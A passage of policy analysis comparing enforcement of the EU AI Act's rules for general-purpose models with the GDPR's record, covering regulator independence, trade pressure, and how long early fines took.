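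The AI Office is also more exposed to politics than Ireland's regulator. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee the protection of personal data, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates tariffs with Washington. The brief delay to Google's fine shows how enforcement and trade negotiations can conflict.

The Charter also helps protect the GDPR, somewhat as California's rules on ballot measures protect the CCPA. The EU could repeal the GDPR, but the courts would still have to enforce the underlying right, including against EU legislation that violated it. Europeans have no comparable right to safety frameworks for AI models. That difference may matter in the long run, since the Commission left the GDPR's main duties alone for nine years after its adoption, while the EU amended the AI Act after two.

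The GDPR's survival gives some reason to expect the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models to last, but the GDPR is only one law, and it has unusually strong legal protection. Its survival is weaker evidence of how firmly the EU will enforce those rules. The absence of fines after four months means very little, because no regulator had imposed a large GDPR fine by then either. France took eight months to fine Google under the GDPR, and the same period under the AI Act would end in early April 2027.

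Even then, a decision not to pursue OpenAI or Anthropic could mean either that the Commission had given in to American pressure or that its lawyers had concluded that the research exemption applies. In the second case, stronger enforcement would not help, and the EU would have to amend the Act to make it stricter.
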